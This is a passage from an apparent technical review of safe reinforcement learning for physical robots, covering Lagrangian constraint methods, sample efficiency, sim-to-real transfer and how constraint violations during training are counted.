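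The arm learned the task, with results comparable to those of policies trained in simulation. The experiment shows that a Lagrangian method can learn manipulation on hardware, but not how safely. Honari and colleagues report jerk, acceleration and success rate, but not how long training took or how many spills and collisions occurred. Honari's longer account of the experiment also omits these figures.

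### No hardware training for WCSAC, LAMBDA or SafeDreamer

The experiments that introduced WCSAC, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer were all in simulation. No published work appears to show any of the three learning from scratch on a physical robot. The main reason to use them on hardware is their efficiency in real-world steps, which is therefore untested on physical robots. Robots that start from a policy learned in a simulator or from recorded data are a different case, because their worst early mistakes don't happen on the hardware.

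Some Lagrangian policies have been run on physical robots but not trained on them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, trained SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC in simulation and put the policies on an A1, a quadruped with twelve motors. Neither could complete the walking task. SAC-Lagrangian's failure isn't surprising, because it had already learned to stand still in simulation. WCSAC had learned to walk in simulation at the lower of two speeds, so its failure suggests that good simulated results may not carry over. Their own algorithm, which replaces the multiplier with a penalty that rises steeply near the limit, produced a policy that did walk. The robot accelerated less than in simulation because the simulator did not represent its rubber feet properly.

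In *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Heo and colleagues trained several methods for 4 million simulated steps and tested them on the wheeled Jackal robot among obstacles and pedestrians. SAC with a controlled multiplier had a total cost of 27.6 per episode, while their own method had a cost of 3.7 and nearly as much reward. Their method gives the policy λ as an input so that the user can choose it after training. But it draws λ at random for each training episode, so it often runs unsafe policies even late in training, which does no damage in a simulator but would be a poor way to learn on hardware.

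### Faster learning without a cost limit

Meanwhile, unconstrained learners have become much faster. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained an A1 to walk in 20 minutes, using about 20,000 real time steps. They used a version of SAC with 20 critic updates per time step. To keep the critics stable at this rate, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside it. In their simulations, several ways of stabilising the critics worked about equally well, and plain SAC with 20 updates per time step needed about 30,000 time steps.

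The robot learned to walk in all four runs on flat ground covered with foam tiles, and also on a mattress, wood mulch, grass and a hiking trail. After five minutes on flat ground, it could edge forward but was unsteady. After ten, it took large steps but didn't keep its balance, and after 15, it moved more cautiously and stayed upright.

Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, used a model that is only partly learned. For a Go1 quadruped, the designer already knows the mass of each part, the geometry and the effect of gravity. The equation of motion is

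M q̈ + C + G = B τ + external forces

where q̈ is the acceleration of the body and joints, M describes the distribution of mass, C and G are the effects of rotation and gravity, and Bτ is the push from the motors. The networks have to learn only the external forces, mainly contact with the ground and friction. SAC then trains on a mixture of recorded steps and imagined rollouts of up to 20 steps. In simulation, this model predicted the robot's motion much better than one learned entirely from data.

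The robot often fell at first but became robust after a minute and a half of motion. After three minutes it walked at 0.98 metres a second on hard ground. The policy explored randomly only in the imagined rollouts. On the physical robot it always took its average action, because added noise had made the movements unacceptably erratic. This directly reduces the risk from SAC's randomness without requiring a cost limit.

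The table compares these systems with the two Minitaur studies. DayDreamer, like LAMBDA, trains a policy inside a learned world model; its figures come from Smith and colleagues.

| System | Robot | Real steps | Approximate motion | Learned safety penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur | 160,000 | 53 minutes | no |
| Ha and colleagues | Minitaur | 60,000 per policy | 20 minutes per policy | yes |
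| DayDreamer | A1 | 72,000 | 1 hour | no |
| Smith and colleagues | A1 | 20,000 | 17 minutes | no |
| Levy and colleagues | Go1 | 18,000 | 3 minutes | no |

The last two systems used almost the same number of control steps, but the A1 moved for more than five times as long as the Go1 because it took 20 steps a second and the Go1 took 100. Falls take time to develop, so minutes of motion are probably a better measure of exposure to them than steps. Even if the Go1 had fallen every three seconds during its first minute and a half, it would have fallen only 30 times.

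These robots had no cost limit, but other measures protected them. The A1 could move its joints only within a narrow range around a standing pose, and Smith and colleagues changed that pose after early tests to reduce failures. In simulation, the robot made no progress without the restricted range, so the restriction made learning both safer and faster. They also had to correct the reward, which originally measured speed in the direction the robot's body was facing. The robot learned to dive onto its head because that counted as fast forward movement. They removed this incentive by measuring speed along the ground instead.

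The Go1 had similar help from a gait generator, which moved its feet up and down in rhythm so that the policy only had to adjust the steps. The reward also included small fixed penalties for tilting and excessive motor forces. Such measures require knowing the robot well, and they suit walking better than crossing a room full of unfamiliar obstacles. None of these studies reports the number of falls on hardware, so it is not known whether the fastest unconstrained learner fell less often than the constrained Minitaur.

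### What simulation leaves out

The Minitaur needed more than 12 seconds to get up after a fall, so recovering from 100 falls would take more than 20 minutes, whereas a simulator resets the robot instantly. The robot also kept getting tangled in its cables until Ha and colleagues hung them from a swinging rod above it.

Wear builds up even when the robot never breaks a constraint. An untrained policy's jerky movements strain the motors, so Ha and colleagues passed every command through a filter that removed fast changes. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that such a filter slows learning, because the effect of an action then depends on earlier actions that aren't included in the policy's input. Protecting the motors can therefore increase the number of training steps, which gives the robot more chances to fall.

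Delays cause a similar problem. On the first Minitaur, the lag between measuring, deciding and moving made learning significantly worse until Haarnoja and colleagues gave the policy its last five observations and actions. Without such a history, a cost critic would probably also attribute a fall to the wrong action. Computing speed can also limit learning. One program that Smith and colleagues tried could process only 7.5 steps a second, when the robot needed 20. Their final version could have handled 120 on a laptop.

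A simulator can also detect exactly when a violation occurs. On a real robot, a motion sensor can easily measure tilt, but detecting a spill requires a camera, a scale or a person watching. Even speed measurements can be unreliable. The A1's built-in speed estimate was systematically too low. The robot still learned to walk, but under a speed limit the same error would hide violations and let λ fall while the robot was moving too fast.

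Hardware studies have very few runs. Ha and colleagues repeated their main experiment three times, and Smith and colleagues four times. If one in five training runs broke a motor, there would be about an even chance of seeing no broken motors in three runs.

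## Starting from a simulator or recorded data, so that early violations do not happen on the robot

A robot that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings has to run into some hazards before it can predict them. For example, two rooms might look identical, but touching a certain cabinet counts as a violation only in the second. Until the robot touches the cabinet, it receives the same data in both rooms, so it explores them in the same way. If it would touch the cabinet in the first room, it will also touch it in the second. A more sample-efficient method may learn to avoid the cabinet after fewer collisions, but it can't prevent the first one.

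Pretraining moves that phase off the robot. A simulated robot can hit cabinets thousands of times without breaking anything, and learning from recorded data causes no new violations. The designer can then start the physical robot with a trained policy, critics, a world model, a full replay buffer or a tuned value of λ. A policy that already steers around obstacles prevents many early accidents, but a cost critic or world model is needed to judge whether a new action is dangerous. Both learn this only if the simulator or the recordings include accidents, and demonstrations by a careful operator usually don't.

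### When the simulator and the robot differ

Simulators get friction, motor strength and delays slightly wrong. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many simulated versions of the robot with different physical properties. The simplest way to add a cost limit is to constrain the average over these versions, but a policy can meet that limit and still exceed it on some of them. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, and a policy makes 10 on each of nine simulated floors and 130 on a slippery tenth. The average is 22, which meets the limit, but if the real floor is like the slippery one, the robot makes more than five times as many unsafe steps as allowed.

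In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on how large the gap can get:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × average mismatch

Both costs are discounted. The mismatch is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the robot produce after the same action, and L is the highest rate at which the future cost changes between nearby states. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, a mismatch of 0.01 per step could add 0.99 to the discounted cost, compared with a usual limit of about 2.5.

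Nobody can measure the mismatch between simulator and robot without data from the robot, so SPiDR estimates it. It applies each action in several randomised simulators and adds the weighted variance of the resulting states to the cost. The policy then avoids manoeuvres whose outcome depends on unknown physical details. On two physical robots, policies trained this way met their cost limits without further learning. However, like the disagreement between CAL's critics, this estimate misses errors that all the simulators share, such as the omission of tyre slip.

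### A critic and a multiplier from recorded data

Starting from recorded data can also make a learner too cautious. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained a policy and critics on recorded data, then continued with SAC-Lagrangian on a simulated task with a cost limit of 20. The pretrained policy began reasonably well but then did worse than a learner with no pretraining. Its cost stayed far below the limit while its reward hardly improved.

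They trace this partly to the cost critic. Most of the recorded steps were safe, so the critic predicted almost no cost for familiar actions. Methods that learn from recordings also raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, so that the policy doesn't rely on untested predictions. Once the robot can test its actions, this penalty makes the policy less likely to try new ones.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Marvel, retrains both critics on the same recordings without the penalty before the robot takes its first step. In simulation, it found a policy with a much higher return after a few online updates and stayed within the limit. The retrained critics tended to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which the researchers welcome because it encourages exploration. On a physical robot, this optimism could lead to hazards that the recordings don't cover.

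Training on recordings doesn't supply a reliable starting value for λ either. In the earlier gradient ascent example, raising λ from 0 to the required value of 1 took 1,000 unsafe steps beyond the allowance. Starting too high wastes time instead, which is usually better on hardware. If λ starts at 5 and the robot makes no unsafe steps, λ falls by 0.25 per round of ten episodes and takes 160 episodes, or 53 minutes of motion, to reach 1. Marvel shortens this wait with a PID rule that adapts its own gains.

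The choice of cost signal for λ also matters more at the switch to the robot, when the critic has seen little or no robot data. Hogewind and colleagues set λ from measured episode costs, which avoids relying on that critic.

### Forgetting during naive fine-tuning

A pretrained policy can also get worse as soon as it starts learning on the robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 100 training runs on three physical robots. A Franka arm had to lift a cube using camera images, a Go1 quadruped to follow joystick commands, and a race car to park. All three learned with SAC, starting from policies trained in simulation.

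They describe the failure as a downward spiral. The simulator-trained critic is wrong about some of the states that the real robot reaches. The actor moves towards actions whose value the critic overestimates, which takes the robot into states that the critic knows even less about. The next batch of data then shifts the critic's targets again before it has caught up. Their analysis bounds how far the critic's error distorts one actor update:

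distortion ≤ β × C × q^M × e

Here e is the critic's error, q is the fraction of it that remains after one critic update, M is the number of critic updates per actor update, β is the actor's learning rate, and C is the actor's sensitivity to the critic. If q is 0.9, about 12% of the error remains after 20 critic updates.

Their training procedure follows from this formula. They updated the actor once for every 20 critic updates and gave it a low learning rate. When they updated both networks equally often at the same learning rate, training was unstable and did not improve the policy on any of the three robots. Keeping old data in the replay buffer also helped, because it made the critic's targets change more gradually. They began with half old and half new data and shifted to new data alone.

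If the old data are no longer available, the robot can first run its pretrained policy unchanged to fill the buffer. This took 1,250 steps on the race car, or 21 seconds of driving at 60 steps a second. The quadruped and the car lost noticeable performance without this warm start, but the arm did not need it. With the full recipe, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including resets.

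These experiments had no cost limit, and people reset the robots and kept them safe. A constrained learner's cost critic would also be wrong after the switch. Slower actor updates should help there too, but this study doesn't measure their effect on violations.

### Lagrangian fine-tuning from a safe policy

Starting from a safe policy doesn't guarantee that a Lagrangian method stays safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* by giving several methods the same starting policy and the same kind of learned world model. One baseline, Primal-Dual, is a standard Lagrangian method. Another, CRPO, has no multiplier and lowers cost when the policy is over the limit and raises reward otherwise. They chose these baselines because practitioners would normally use them to fine-tune a pretrained policy.

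For five simulated tasks, they trained a cautious starting policy under altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued training under the true dynamics. They recorded the highest average cost per episode that each method reached during learning, using five seeds. Only their own algorithm, SOOPER, stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. Where a baseline also stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned similar or higher reward.

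The baselines likely violated the limit because a cautious policy leaves room below it, and nothing stops the policy from moving towards higher reward until it has crossed the limit. All the methods used a learned world model, so poor sample efficiency can't easily explain the difference.

The highest cost measures how bad the worst moment was but not how many violations occurred. A method that exceeded the limit once could have the same maximum as one that stayed over it for half of training. Wendl and colleagues also estimated each average from 128 episodes, which would take a robot 43 minutes if an episode lasted 20 seconds.

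Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the starting policy. If the total reaches the cost limit, SOOPER switches to the starting policy. The proof that this keeps the expected cost within the limit, with high probability, assumes that the starting policy is safe, that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the dynamics and cost change gradually. CRPO with the same fallback also learned safely, though more slowly than SOOPER, so a Lagrangian method could probably use the fallback too.

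The starting policy also speeds up learning. When Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, learners that started from scratch failed to solve the task within 200 episodes. SOOPER succeeded by starting from a policy trained on the larger goal. A version that used the same policy and braked whenever it predicted danger was safe but learned more slowly.

They then trained SOOPER on a physical race car, which took 60 actions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of a collision increased with the car's kinetic energy. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car learned to roughly double that policy's reward. Its average cost over five seeds stayed within the limit throughout.

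In a second version, they trained the starting policy on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved it within the limit. The simulator-trained policy had collected those steps, so this version also depended on the simulator. The hardware experiments show that a real robot can improve a good starting policy while staying within a cost limit, but they included no Lagrangian baseline, so they do not show that a multiplier alone would be enough.

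### SafeDojo: a multiplier inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a related idea to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policy does all its trial and error inside a world model that generates video, with 16 imagined attempts for each starting image. One network scores progress on the task, and another predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2.

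SafeDojo does use a Lagrange multiplier. It compares each attempt's reward and cost with those of the other attempts and trains the policy on

combined advantage = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

The method is on-policy, but its data come from the video model, so discarding them wastes only computation. The video model learned from collisions in a conventional simulator, using 750 recorded attempts with a collision and 750 without for each group of four tasks. For the physical robot, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

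On the simulated tasks used for training, SafeDojo completed 53.3% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45.0% for the best baseline. With obstacles in new places, the rates were 49.6% and 49.5%. On physical robots, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts across five tasks, and 70% without a collision. Both averages were the highest of the methods tested, but there were few trials.

The starting value of λ made a large difference. The table shows the results for one simulated task.

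| Starting λ | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, and λ could fall by at most 0.01 per update, so there was little time to correct a bad starting value. Keeping λ fixed at 0.3 gave 68% task success and 46% without a collision, close to the result with automatic adjustment. On this task, choosing a good starting value for λ mattered more than adjusting it during training. The final policy's imagined cost was 0.10, half the limit, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove that the real robot meets its constraint.

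### Training entirely in simulation

If the simulator is good enough, the robot doesn't need to learn on hardware at all. The designer can train a constrained policy in simulation and deploy it unchanged, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. Sample efficiency then matters little, because thousands of simulated robots can run in parallel and the extra samples an on-policy method needs don't put hardware at risk. The real robot can violate constraints only when it runs the finished policy.

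Simulation also lets the designer discard bad runs before they affect the robot. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated quadruped with the full version of their algorithm, and two of five seeds clearly exceeded its torque limit. On a real robot, those runs would have strained the motors before the designer could discard the policies.

PPO-EAL combines PPO with an augmented Lagrangian and raises λ faster when the cost is increasing. Ding and colleagues used it to train a robot arm to fit a gear onto a shaft, then ran the policy on a real arm without further learning. The policy succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 30% for unconstrained PPO. In successful trials, the average peak contact force was 53.4 newtons with PPO, 28.7 with a basic version that lacks the faster λ increase, and 21.5 with PPO-EAL.

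Even 21.5 newtons is above the 15-newton threshold used in training. The constraint allowed the force to exceed that threshold on 0.2% of steps, or about 0.02 seconds in a ten-second trial, so a brief peak would not necessarily violate it. But Ding and colleagues report only peak forces for the hardware, not how long the force stayed above 15 newtons, so it is unclear whether the real arm met the constraint. The force figures also exclude failed trials.

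A plain multiplier may be enough when simulated data are plentiful. PPO-Lagrangian met every limit on the four simulated benchmark tasks in the same paper, though on one task it earned about half as much reward as PPO-EAL.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) do without a learned multiplier or penalty weight in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, chooses the policy change ξ that is closest to the direction of higher reward and satisfies

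αg + ∇g · ξ + (β/2) |ξ|² ≤ 0

where g is the cost minus the limit, and α and β are constants. Take a policy with one parameter, α = β = 1, a cost gradient of 1 and a reward gradient of 2. With g = −0.5, the permitted change is 0.41 instead of 2. At the limit it is zero, and with g = 0.4 it is −0.55, which lowers the cost. The policy therefore slows down before it reaches the limit, without waiting for a multiplier to rise.

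Mestres and colleagues trained a G1 humanoid to squat in simulation. With RSGF-RL, it had fewer violations than with PPO-Lagrangian and earned very similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but only with the right penalty weight. They then ran RSGF-RL policies on a physical G1 and a small drone without further training. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, but Mestres and colleagues give no violation rates for the hardware. They also state that their experiments don't meet some conditions of their safety proof.

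### When deployment without learning fails

Zero-shot transfer works worst where simulators are least accurate, as in tasks with complicated contact or camera images. In experiments by As, Tirumala and colleagues, SAC and PPO performed equally well in simulation, but both did much worse on the real robots than SAC did after further learning. The SAC-trained arm found the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car overshot its parking place because the simulator modelled drifting poorly. Overshooting next to a wall would violate a safety constraint, though a failed grasp may be harmless.

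The quadruped result is weaker evidence against zero-shot transfer, because the researchers trained it on a narrow range of speeds to leave room for improvement. A policy trained on the full range, with 8,192 randomised simulations in parallel, worked well on the robot without further learning. A policy trained with only 128 simulations looked just as good in simulation but was less stable on the robot. For walking on ordinary ground, there may be little reason to accept the risks of learning on hardware.

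Randomising more widely can protect against a larger range of errors, but it tends to produce a slow, cautious policy. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a fixed policy also becomes outdated as joints wear and temperatures change. They pretrained a policy for a KUKA arm in randomised simulation, under a cost limit, and kept adapting it on the real arm. To prevent forgetting, they penalised changes to the network weights that mattered most in simulation. They also cut the cost limit to a tenth during adaptation to leave a margin for errors. Adapting to one target took 100 episodes of up to ten seconds, or at most 17 minutes of motion.

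Whether fine-tuning is worth the violations it causes depends on how long the robot will be used. If fine-tuning causes 1,000 extra unsafe steps but then prevents two per episode, it will have prevented as many as it caused after 500 episodes, or less than three hours of motion with 20-second episodes. For a robot that will work for months, a small improvement can justify the extra violations, provided that none of them destroys the robot.

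## Whether fewer training steps mean fewer violations

A robot that learns in fewer steps commits fewer violations in total, unless its cost rate rises by at least the factor by which the steps fall. Few papers report the figures needed to check this, and the papers that report them count different things. The table lists the published numbers for methods from the earlier sections. All of these numbers come from simulation, and a dash marks a figure that the paper gives only in a plot.

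| Task | Method | Training steps | Cost rate | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach goals | LAMBDA | 1 million | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| Point, reach goals (harder) | LAMBDA | 1 million | 4.3% | 43,000 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 6.55% | 655,000 |
| Car, reach goals | LAMBDA | 1 million | 3.6% | 36,000 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 2.42% | 242,000 |
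| Point, press buttons | LAMBDA | 2 million | 3.8% | 76,000 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 3.05% | 305,000 |
| Point, push a box | LAMBDA | 2 million | 1.7% | 34,000 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 1.37% | 137,000 |
| Doggo, reach goals | LAMBDA | 2 million | 4.6% | 92,000 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 100 million | 4.22% | 4,220,000 |
| Point, reach goals (smooth cost) | Off-policy TRC | – | – | 45,238 |
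| Driving, three scenarios | CAL | 1.5 million | 0.26% | 3,958 |
| | COX-Q | 1.5 million | 0.30% | 4,582 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1.5 million | 0.35% | 5,290 |
| | ORAC, with COX-Q's critics | 1.5 million | 0.70% | 10,641 |
| | PPO with PID control | 1.5 million | 0.93% | 14,179 |

The totals for LAMBDA and PPO-Lagrangian are the cost rate times the number of steps. As and colleagues give PPO-Lagrangian's cost rates only as fractions of unconstrained PPO's, but they give LAMBDA's both as fractions and as absolute values, so PPO-Lagrangian's absolute rates can be calculated. On the first task, LAMBDA's rate is 0.034, which is 0.483 times PPO's, so PPO's rate is 0.0704. PPO-Lagrangian's rate is 0.419 times that, or 0.0295.

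The driving figures are the total collisions and departures from the road across three separate training runs per method. Li and colleagues left out the first 5,120 of the 512,000 steps in each run.

The table omits SafeDreamer and CAL's original experiments. Huang and colleagues define the cost rate but report numbers only for SafeDreamer's trained policies. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and colleagues conclude that CAL made fewer violations than on-policy methods, but they plot training cost per episode and don't give totals. On their speed-limit tasks the cost is the speed itself, so adding it up would not count violations.

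### How long the baselines ran

The comparison with LAMBDA depends on how many steps the baselines' rates cover. As and colleagues give 10 million steps beside their learning curves, and 100 million for Doggo. Ray and colleagues used the same protocol. But one sentence in As and colleagues' main text could mean that every method's results come from the first 1 or 2 million steps.

The rates more plausibly cover the longer runs. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was within the limit on four of the six tasks. On three of those four, its cost rate is close to the 2.5% that the limit allows, as expected from a long run spent mostly near the limit. If the rates covered equally short runs, LAMBDA would have had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian on five of the six tasks.

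### The break-even rate

Suppose one method trains for 1 million steps, of which 3% are unsafe, and another trains for 10 million, of which 2.5% are unsafe. The first takes 30,000 unsafe steps and the second takes 250,000. The first would lose its advantage only if its unsafe rate reached 25%, or if the second could stop after 1.2 million steps with a usable policy.

LAMBDA trained for between a fifth and a fiftieth as many steps as PPO-Lagrangian, so its cost rate would have to be 5 to 50 times as high, depending on the task, for their total costs to be equal. Its rate was only 0.66 to 1.5 times as high. Its total cost was a quarter of PPO-Lagrangian's on the box and button tasks, about a fifteenth on the harder goal task and a 46th on Doggo. A clearly lower cost rate contributed to the reduction on the harder goal task, but on every other task the reduction came only from training for fewer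 steps.

### Violations during and after learning

A robot usually makes many violations while it finds out what is dangerous, and then fewer at a steadier rate. If the first phase lasts L steps with a fraction p of them unsafe, and the rate afterwards is q, a run of N steps contains

total violations = pL + q(N − L)

If a learning phase lasts 200,000 steps and 15% of them are unsafe, the robot commits 30,000 violations. The table shows how many violations it would avoid by stopping earlier, and how many by learning about the danger in half as many steps.

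| Steady rate | Stop after 1 million steps | Stop after 10 million steps | Halve the learning phase, stop after 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 50,000 | 275,000 | 262,500 |
| 0.1% | 30,800 | 39,800 | 24,900 |
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |

If the steady violation rate is 2.5% of steps, most violations come after the learning phase, so a shorter run avoids most of them. If the rate is 0.1%, stopping nine million steps earlier avoids only 9,000 violations, so learning about the danger sooner helps more than shortening the run.

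Lagrangian methods tend towards the first row, because λ falls whenever the cost is under the limit, and the policy's cost then rises towards the limit. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, CAL's training cost per episode became steadier and moved closer to the limit over time.

A rough split of LAMBDA's violations on the first task shows the same pattern. Its trained policy made 11.2 unsafe steps per test episode, or 11,200 per million steps. The trained policy's rate therefore accounts for 11,200 of LAMBDA's training violations, and the remaining 22,800 are extra violations from learning. If PPO-Lagrangian settled at its limit of 25, the same split gives 250,000 violations at the trained policy's rate and 45,000 extra, out of 295,000. LAMBDA therefore saved about 22,000 violations by making fewer mistakes while learning, and about 239,000 in the part due to the trained policy's rate. More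 than nine tenths of its advantage came from not running an already trained policy at the limit for millions more steps.

Off-policy TRC is closer to the second row. Kim and Oh report 45,238 violations during training and a rate of 0.0007 per step. The rate presumably describes the trained policy, since reaching that total at 0.0007 per step would take 65 million steps. If so, another million steps would add only about 700 violations. Increasing the number of stored steps used per update from 2,000 to 10,000 had a much larger effect, reducing the total from 85,211 to 27,951. Kim and Oh explain that a larger batch makes the update direction more accurate, so the constraint cost falls earlier in training. The larger batch also lowered the return by about 15%.

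SafeDreamer's steady rate on the wheel-skid task is even lower. Its cost was near zero within 200,000 steps, and the trained policy averaged 0.04 per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps, another 10 million steps at that rate would add about 400 skids.

A designer can also lower the steady rate directly by setting a stricter limit, but this may lengthen training. Huang and colleagues trained SafeDreamer's background version with a limit of zero on some tasks, but it needed more data to converge.

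### Whether faster learners err more per step

An algorithm that learns from old data changes its policy more between measured episodes, and it might also explore more boldly. Either could raise the cost rate. The rate seems to have risen with MBPPO-Lagrangian in Jayant and Bhatnagar's results. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, it needed 78% fewer steps but had only about 60% fewer violations, so its rate per step was about 1.8 times as high. The rate would have had to be 4.4 times as high to cancel out the benefit of taking fewer steps.

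In the driving experiments, by contrast, SAC-Lagrangian had 63% fewer unsafe events than the on-policy method, PPO with PID control, after the same number of steps. PPO was probably still learning after 512,000 steps, since it also had the most collisions in the tests after training (709 in 6,000 runs, against 282 for SAC-Lagrangian). Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

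How the off-policy methods explored made a large difference to the number of unsafe events. ORAC and COX-Q used the same kind of critics, but ORAC, which explores without a cost limit, had 2.3 times as many unsafe events as COX-Q. ORAC had three quarters as many as the on-policy method, so exploring without a cost limit can cancel most of the benefit of reusing stored data.

Careless use of old data can also increase violations. Kim and Oh tested a version of their algorithm that treated old data as if the current policy had collected them, and it caused more violations than the version that corrected its estimate. Wu and colleagues found that extra updates alone did not help the methods they compared with CAL meet the constraint. Wendl and colleagues' Lagrangian baseline used a world model but still exceeded its limit on at least one task.

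In some tasks, safety and fast learning support each other. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic on an easy task and then uses it on a harder one. As in Meta SAC-Lag, the critic estimates the discounted probability of a future failure. On the harder task, the robot rules out candidate actions whose estimate is too high, and the policy is trained with a Lagrange multiplier to prefer safe actions.

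A simulated Minitaur first learned to walk at 0.3 metres a second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. With this method, it fell about 5% of the time and learned faster and more steadily than with plain SAC, which led to about three times as many falls. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that plain SAC kept trying unsafe policies, and the resulting falls ended episodes early and lowered the reward. However, when a robot hand had to rotate a cube, plain SAC performed better, although it dropped the cube more often.

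These percentages cover only the second task. They exclude failures during pre-training, which matter if that phase also takes place on the robot. In the clearest test of what a learned multiplier contributes, Ha and colleagues kept the learner the same, and their simulated Minitaur fell less than half as often with the multiplier as without it.

### Equal steps and equal reward

Comparing methods after the same number of steps favours those that make little progress, because a robot that barely moves rarely hits anything. On the Car task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was a third lower than LAMBDA's. At those rates, PPO-Lagrangian would have made 24,200 violations in 1 million steps and LAMBDA 36,000. But a comparison at equal reward favours LAMBDA, because PPO-Lagrangian earned only a fifth of LAMBDA's return even after 10 million steps and 242,000 violations.

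On the box task, LAMBDA made 34,000 violations but rarely got the box to its goal. CPO made about 378,000 and achieved eight times the return, but it ended above the cost limit. Neither run produced a robot that could push boxes safely, so LAMBDA's lower total is hard to count as an improvement.

Kim and Oh score each episode by dividing its reward by one plus its number of violations. An episode with a reward of 14 scores 14 without violations, 7 with one violation and 1.3 with ten. This prevents a method from scoring well by ignoring safety, but a single violation halves the score, whatever the reward.

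Huang and colleagues rank agents first by whether they meet the cost limit after training, then rank those that do by return. How quickly the cost falls during training only breaks ties. A method could therefore rank first even if it made the most violations while learning.

Two off-policy methods can rank differently on safety during training and after it. ORAC had fewer collisions than CAL in the driving tests (143 versus 245), but 2.7 times as many unsafe events during training. ORAC may be the better choice for a car that learns in a simulator, although it tends to run out of time, but the number of unsafe events during training would rule it out for a car that learns on the road.

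### A robot that keeps working or learning

A robot keeps operating after training, and a policy at the cost limit still takes 25 unsafe steps per thousand. Suppose LAMBDA's robot from the first task runs until it has taken 10 million steps in total. If it stays at the cost limit, the last 9 million steps add 225,000 violations, for a total of 259,000, only 12% below PPO-Lagrangian's 295,000.

At LAMBDA's measured cost of 11.2 per episode, the total would be about 135,000, less than half of PPO-Lagrangian's. But most of that advantage comes from LAMBDA's more cautious final policy, and a designer might get similar caution from a slower method by lowering its cost limit.

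So early convergence makes little difference to total violations over a long working life if the dangers stay the same and both robots work at the same rate. It makes more difference if the dangers change. A robot that moves to a new building ten times may need ten learning phases. By the estimates above, these phases would add 228,000 violations with LAMBDA and 450,000 with PPO-Lagrangian if each move requires learning from scratch.

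Early convergence also helps if the robot is more dangerous while learning than while working. A trained robot can stop choosing actions at random, and its designer can block unsafe actions with a filter that might have interfered with learning.

### Violations from tuning runs

Published totals are for single runs with settings the researchers had already chosen. For a new task, As and colleagues recommend tuning four of LAMBDA's settings: the initial multiplier, initial penalty, penalty growth rate and cost discount factor. Trying two alternatives for each, one setting at a time, takes nine runs including the default. At 34,000 violations each, these runs would total 306,000, slightly more than a single run of PPO-Lagrangian.

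PPO-Lagrangian also needs tuning, so the ratio between the methods may stay about the same when tuning is counted. But a designer whose slow method already works could end up worse off by switching to a fast one with many unfamiliar settings.

Kim and Oh's experiments allow a similar calculation with measured totals. They tried seven settings for the use of stored data. Running each once would cause about 339,000 violations, roughly 294,000 more than one run with the default. The best setting saves about 17,000 violations per run compared with the default, so it would take about 17 more runs to offset the extra violations from the search. The researchers ran five seeds per setting, causing about 1.7 million violations in total, which did no harm because the experiments were in a simulator.

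Srinivasan and colleagues choose the failure threshold and the discount factor during pre-training, because they consider it unsafe to tune them on the target task. This works if the two tasks are similar enough for the same settings to suit both.

### From unsafe steps to damage

The totals in the table can't be compared across simulators. Safety Gym counts crossing a hazard zone marked on the floor as unsafe, so many of LAMBDA's 34,000 unsafe steps would not damage a real robot. Each of CAL's 3,958 driving events was a collision or a departure from the road. That total was the lowest of the five methods, but it is still far too high for training a real car.

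Whether a tenfold reduction in violations saves the robot depends on how fragile the robot is. If every violation is a physical contact lasting half a second, or 25 steps, LAMBDA makes 1,360 contacts on the first task and PPO-Lagrangian makes 11,800. If each contact also has the same independent chance of breaking the robot, its chances of getting through training intact are as follows.

| Chance of breaking per contact | After 1,360 contacts | After 11,800 contacts |
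|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | under 0.01% |
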